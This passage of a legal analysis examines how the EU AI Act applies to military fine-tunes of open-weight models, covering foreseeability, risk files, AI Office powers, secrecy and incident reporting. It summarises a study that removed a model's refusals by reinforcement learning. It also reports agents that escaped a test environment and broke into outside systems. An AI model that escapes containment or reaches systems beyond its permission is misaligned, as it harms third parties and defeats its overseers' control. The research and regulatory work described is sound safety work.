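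A better version of the argument is that the Act should not regulate indirectly what Article 2(3) excludes. If a developer had to assess how an army's tool affected the battlefield, it might need information the army wanted to keep secret. If it then had to reduce the risk, it might have to refuse to support the army. This is a serious objection to some mitigation measures, because the Act must not affect the member states' powers over national security. It is a much weaker objection to the assessment itself, because a developer can test its own model for dangerous abilities without inspecting or restricting anything an army does.

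Under the intermediate reading, the original provider must assess only those effects of military fine-tuning that could amount to a systemic risk in the Union. This reading fits the text best, because Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the Union market and Article 55(1)(b) refers to risks "at Union level". The duty then does not depend on the purpose of the fine-tune. For example, the provider must assess a derivative that helps to attack computer networks, because the same ability could disrupt hospitals and power stations in the Union.

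This reading leaves out some grave harms. If an army uses a derivative to choose targets in a distant war and kills civilians because the model misread a location, the deaths may have no significant impact on the Union market. International humanitarian law applies to the strike, but the developer's systemic-risk assessment probably does not have to cover it. That changes if the same weakness could cause harm in the Union, for example because emergency services use versions of the model that also misread locations.

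### Evidence that a developer could foresee military fine-tuning

The best evidence that military adaptation was foreseeable is the developer's own dealings with the defence sector. A contract to supply a ministry, a request for help from a defence contractor or a sales presentation for armed forces would make foreseeability hard to deny. Fine-tuning through an API also leaves evidence, because customers upload their training examples to the developer's servers, although the developer's privacy terms may restrict who can look at the examples.

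Licence terms are useful but ambiguous evidence of whether the developer foresaw military use. A clause that expressly permits military use shows that the developer expected it, while one that forbids it shows that the developer had at least thought about it. The Code's monitoring methods include collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. A licence that doesn't mention military use shows little, because most open licences permit uses that their drafters never considered.

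A licence that bans military use could also serve as a safeguard, but not a strong one, because it will send law-abiding contractors to other models without stopping hostile groups. In paragraph 84 of its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that an open-source licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. These conditions matter less to the developer of a systemic-risk model, which cannot benefit from the open-source exemption.

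Publications can make military fine-tuning foreseeable even for a developer with no defence customers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and EdgeRunner AI published an account of its military version before the end of the year. Any developer that releases a capable open-weight language model today should expect someone to adapt it for military use.

That kind of foreseeability is general and doesn't show that the developer in Case 1 could have foreseen this contractor, its data or the ministry's plans. The more a developer knows about a particular project, the more specific its assessment should be. A developer with no defence contacts can assess typical military fine-tunes as a group, but one that has read a contractor's training plan should consider the abilities the plan would add.

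### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) provides a practical design for such an assessment. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the researchers fine-tuned a near-final version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They argue that measuring how often a released model refuses unsafe requests is not enough, because determined attackers will change the model.

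One paper assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. This attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch. A developer needs this kind of description to match the abilities of misuse actors under Appendix 3.2.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning in Case 1 would cost about $5,000 in computing time, so a test with a seven-figure budget would cover far more fine-tuning than that contractor did. Reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $13 million for the 400-billion-parameter model, but only about $1.4 million for gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could therefore afford to exceed the threshold for gpt-oss-120b. This casts some doubt on the Commission's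 general assumption that original providers cannot foresee the effects of such changes, at least for smaller models.

The team then used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To increase the model's dangerous abilities, the team gave it specialist tasks and tools. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

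They compared the results with other open-weight models, a version of OpenAI's o3 model that did not refuse requests and, where possible, human experts. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. In four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. Across biology and cybersecurity combined, it performed worse than o3.

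OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also judged that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them significantly. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

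The findings apply to one model from August 2025 and do not carry over to the more capable models released since. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not give the other open-weight models in their comparison the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison may therefore overstate how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models.

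A developer subject to Article 55 could not rely on such a comparison alone. Under the Code, developers judge whether a risk is acceptable mainly against fixed levels of capability, and a rival's earlier release of something similar doesn't make a risk acceptable. OpenAI didn't do this work to comply with Article 55. At 40% utilisation, training gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

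The team briefly tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, for cybersecurity. They found it minimally effective, so they relied mainly on reinforcement learning. A developer that only trained its model on field manuals might therefore underestimate what a skilled modifier could achieve. The team also found that using about half as much biology-related training data did not noticeably weaken the model's biology skills. Reducing sensitive data is therefore not a dependable safeguard without tests of what the model has still learned.

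The study did not cover conventional military tasks. A developer could adapt the study's design by making three test versions of its own model: one without refusals, one trained on public military documents and one trained by reinforcement learning on the most dangerous tasks in its scenarios. It would run the same tests on these and on the released model. Comparing the results would show whether the military text added anything dangerous or most of the danger came from removing the refusals.

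### A file for Case 1

The developer will probably never hear of the contractor in Case 1, so it cannot keep a file on that derivative. It can keep one on light military fine-tuning in general, prepare it before release and use it for every modification of this kind. Neither the Act nor the Code prescribes such a file, but the measures in the Code of Practice suggest what it should contain:

- **The modifications it covers.** The file could cover fine-tunes of up to, say, 100 billion tokens, which is well above the contractor's 2 billion and still less than 1% of the original training. It should describe likely modifiers, their budgets and the data they could obtain.
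- **The evidence of foreseeability.** This would include the licence terms, any contact with defence customers and published examples such as EdgeRunner AI's work, with the date on which the developer learned of each.
- **The risks considered.** The developer should explain how military training could affect each of the four specified risks. It should also record why it included or dismissed conventional weapons, using the Act's definition of systemic risk.
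- **The scenarios.** Two or three would probably be enough, including one in which somebody steals a contractor's derivative and one in which a hostile group repeats the contractor's method.
- **The tests.** The file should give the results for the released model and the test versions, the training each version received and the reasons for thinking that a capable modifier could not do much better.
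- **The decision.** The developer should state the capability level it treats as unacceptable, the remaining margin and how much it relied on refusals, which for an open-weight model should be very little.
- **The conditions for reopening the assessment.** Examples are a published fine-tune that exceeds the developer's own worst-case result, a serious incident with a similar model or a defence contract of the developer's own.

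Much of this already belongs in the Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and Measure 7.2 requires it to name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

The developer does not have to include the contractor's name, its training data or the ministry's operational plans in the file. It also does not have to assess whether the derivative gives soldiers good advice, unless bad advice could cause harm on a systemic scale. If the developer has run the tests and found no material increase in risk, its conclusion can be short.

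If the contractor contacts the developer for technical help, the developer should add what it learns to the file and check whether the project fits the file's assumptions. Training on 2 billion tokens of vocabulary and procedure probably fits them, and a dated note would be enough. If the contractor also wants to remove the refusals or train the model to find software vulnerabilities, the developer should compare the plan with its worst-case tests before agreeing to help.

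## What the AI Office can demand when a derivative is classified

A contractor decides for itself whether its derivative makes it a provider. No authority approves that decision in advance, but the AI Office can check it later. The Office would want to see the delivery papers, the compute records, any test results for the base model and the derivative, and the contracts that show who ordered the training. In a defence project, much of this will probably be secret, and a ministry with no duties under the model rules may hold some of it.

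### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a model's provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

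The power covers only "the provider", which is a problem when the AI Office wants to find out whether a contractor is one. The contractor in Case 1 could reply that it isn't a provider and that the Commission has no power to question it. The Commission cannot fine it for refusing if it is right, but if it is wrong, it risks a fine for the refusal and for the duties it has missed. Sending its token count and a short calculation would be safer than testing the point in court.

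The Commission has even less power over the ministry, which is only a user in Case 1. The original developer is certainly a provider and has to answer, but it probably doesn't know that the derivative exists.

The AI Office therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other non-profit groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

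### Evaluations, corrective measures and fines

*Article 92* allows the AI Office, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, to evaluate a model if the provider's answers are not enough or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure, and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

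The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

The contractor in Case 2 could hand over its own copy of the weights but could not give access to the ministry's servers. Switching off logs on a military network would probably also break the ministry's security rules. The evaluators could avoid both problems by testing a separate copy on the contractor's premises. They would learn what the model can do, but not how the ministry uses it.

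The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. They must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols, but the regulation does not mention national security clearances. When judging their independence, the Commission considers any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem in defence, where the specialists with clearances may already have worked for the contractor.

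Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54. The Commission can also request steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Finally, it can request that the provider restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would achieve little for the open-weight base model but could be very effective for a derivative with one customer.

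The implementing regulation also lets the Commission block a model's supply as an interim measure. In urgent cases, it can do this before opening formal proceedings if it finds a prima facie infringement. A contractor could miss a delivery date as a result. It might argue in court that the regulation goes beyond the Act, since Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures and the Commission adopted the regulation to settle details of procedure.

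Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million limit applies to any firm with a turnover below EUR 500 million, so a specialist contractor with a turnover of EUR 200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access or failed to carry out a measure.

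Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period begins when it stops. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A contractor that supplies a derivative for a decade should therefore keep its compute records for that decade and the ten years after.

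### How the AI Office has used its powers

The first requests, titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models and left out others with which the Commission was already in close contact.

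The questions concerned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv reports that a company risks a fine only if it ignores a second, stricter request. Article 101 does not make this distinction, so it may be the AI Office's practice rather than a legal rule.

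In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's reporting. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

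*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The answer could affect a contractor that lends a ministry a prototype, since the contractor would also rely on the exemption for work before release.

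The Commission published further draft procedural rules on 12 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that they cover the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own model. The rules for model providers are those of July.

None of the published accounts mentions a modified or military model. The list of recipients is not public, so a modifier may have been among them, particularly in the large group that received copyright questions. But the AI Office has not yet publicly applied the one-third criterion to a company.

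### Confidentiality and national security

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only data they strictly need. These rules limit what the AI Office can ask for and what it can do with the answers, but they do not give a contractor a general right to refuse.

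The implementing regulation is less reassuring for defence firms. It protects "business secrets or other confidential information" but has no separate rules for classified documents. If the AI Office opens proceedings against the original developer and the file contains a defence contractor's papers, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, under strict terms. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances.

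A firm that volunteers documents accepts that others may see them under these rules. A contractor that wants to help should therefore send as little secret material as possible and mark it clearly. Contractors must normally send documents electronically. If that is impossible or exceedingly difficult, they can use registered mail, and they can deliver documents by hand only if registered mail is also impossible or exceedingly difficult.

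Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is a stronger protection, but only member states can invoke it. A member state does not have to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. This second rule covers products on a list the Council drew up in 1958, so a language model does not easily fit it.

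A contractor cannot itself invoke Article 346. Its government would have to intervene, for example by forbidding it to hand over the training text. The government could argue that demanding state secrets from the contractor is effectively demanding them from the state. This argument seems right where the ministry supplied the information, but is harder to accept for the contractor's own chip records.

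The Court of Justice held in *Commission v Finland* (C-284/05, 2009), a case about customs duties on military imports, that a state must prove it needs the exception. The Court noted that the officials who handle sensitive data have a duty of confidentiality, but accepted that a state may exceptionally withhold part or all of a document. If the Commission thinks a state is abusing the exception, it can go directly to the Court under Article 348 TFEU, and the Court rules in private.

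By that standard, a government could probably withhold field orders and intelligence reports, but it would struggle to justify withholding a token count, the number of chips or a score on a refusal test. Those figures are most of what the AI Office needs to classify a derivative. Secrecy is more likely to obstruct a full systemic-risk evaluation, because the evaluators may need to know what the model learned.

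Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* may also redact the Model Report they give the AI Office, but only where national security laws that apply to them require it (Measure 7.7). A confidentiality clause in a procurement contract is not enough, because it is not a law. The exception does not appear to be limited to European laws, so an American developer might rely on American secrecy rules. Under Measure 1.4, signatories must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their general safety framework, and that measure contains no such exception.

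This allowance hardly matters in Case 1, because the developer knows no military secrets to redact. It matters more in Case 3, where the developer's report has to cover its own defence version. The AI Office could follow up a heavily redacted report with an Article 91 request, and the government concerned might then invoke Article 346.

### Who knows what in Case 1

The table assumes that the light fine-tune is not a significant change, so the contractor has no model duties.

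| | What it knows | What it must disclose | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | How staff use the derivative, and what has gone wrong | Nothing under the model rules | A summary without secret details |
| Contractor | The training text, compute and test results | Nothing under the model rules, but whatever the contract requires to the ministry | Its compute calculation and test scores, if secrecy law and the contract allow |
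| Original provider | How it trained and tested the base model, but usually nothing about the derivative | Documentation to the AI Office on request, and information about the base model to firms building systems on it | Its test methods and worst-case results |

The Act requires the developer to share information with the contractor, but not the reverse. In the Code, signatories recognise the importance of working with downstream modifiers and of agreeing to share information while protecting what is sensitive. That commitment binds only the developer, and the developer and contractor can reach an agreement only if they know about each other.

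### When the developer never learns of an incident

Suppose the ministry uses the derivative in a planning tool during an exercise in the Union. The tool gives too short a safety distance for live firing, and a civilian dies. A report to the AI Office would depend on the following steps:

1. The ministry's investigators recognise that the model contributed to the error.
2. The ministry tells the contractor, although the inquiry may be secret.
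3. The contractor works out whether the fault came from its own training or from the base model.
4. The contractor tells the developer.
5. The developer reports the incident to the AI Office.

Only the last step is a duty under the model rules. The Code gives a signatory ten days to report a death, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. If the ministry keeps the inquiry secret, the ten days never start. If the developer had monitored public sources and offered a reporting channel, it would not have been negligent, so it would not have broken the Act either.

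If the unreported fault is in the base model, a civilian emergency service may be using the same model with the same weakness. According to the Code, information about an incident is often dispersed and may disappear before the provider learns what happened.

The reporting chain is shorter in Case 2, where the contractor is the provider and has to report serious incidents itself. The contractor still needs the ministry to tell it what happened.

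A contract can partly solve this problem by requiring the ministry to send the contractor a short notice with the model version, the type of error and its severity, but no place, unit or operation. The contractor could then try to reproduce the error on the unmodified base model with invented, unclassified prompts. If the error recurred, the contractor could report it to the developer as an ordinary defect without revealing that anyone had died in a military exercise. This wouldn't work for errors that appear only with classified data.

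### Complaints and whistleblowers

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three reporting channels that the AI Office has opened. Anyone can use the general complaint tool to report suspected breaches within the office's exclusive remit, but people cannot complain about a derivative they have never heard of. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of even the Hugging Face break-in through a company's blog post.

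Downstream providers, the firms that build models into their own systems, also have the right under Article 89(2) to complain about a model's provider. A contractor whose planning tool contained the base model could report that the developer's documentation was inadequate. If the complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the contractor before closing them.

This right does not help a defence ministry that only uses a finished tool. If the tool is exclusively military and so outside the Act, the developer could also argue that the contractor is not a downstream provider in the Act's sense. The AI Office could still act on the contractor's information, since it may monitor providers without a formal complaint, but the contractor might lose its right to a hearing.

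The whistleblower tool is for people who work with model providers, and it is probably the most useful of the three for checking compute. An engineer might know that a contractor reported 2 billion training tokens but used 6 trillion. Invoices for chip time could prove this without revealing any military text.

Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive, (EU) 2019/1937, has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but it leaves national laws on classified information in place. An employee who sent the AI Office a classified incident report could still face prosecution, even if the report showed that the model was dangerous.
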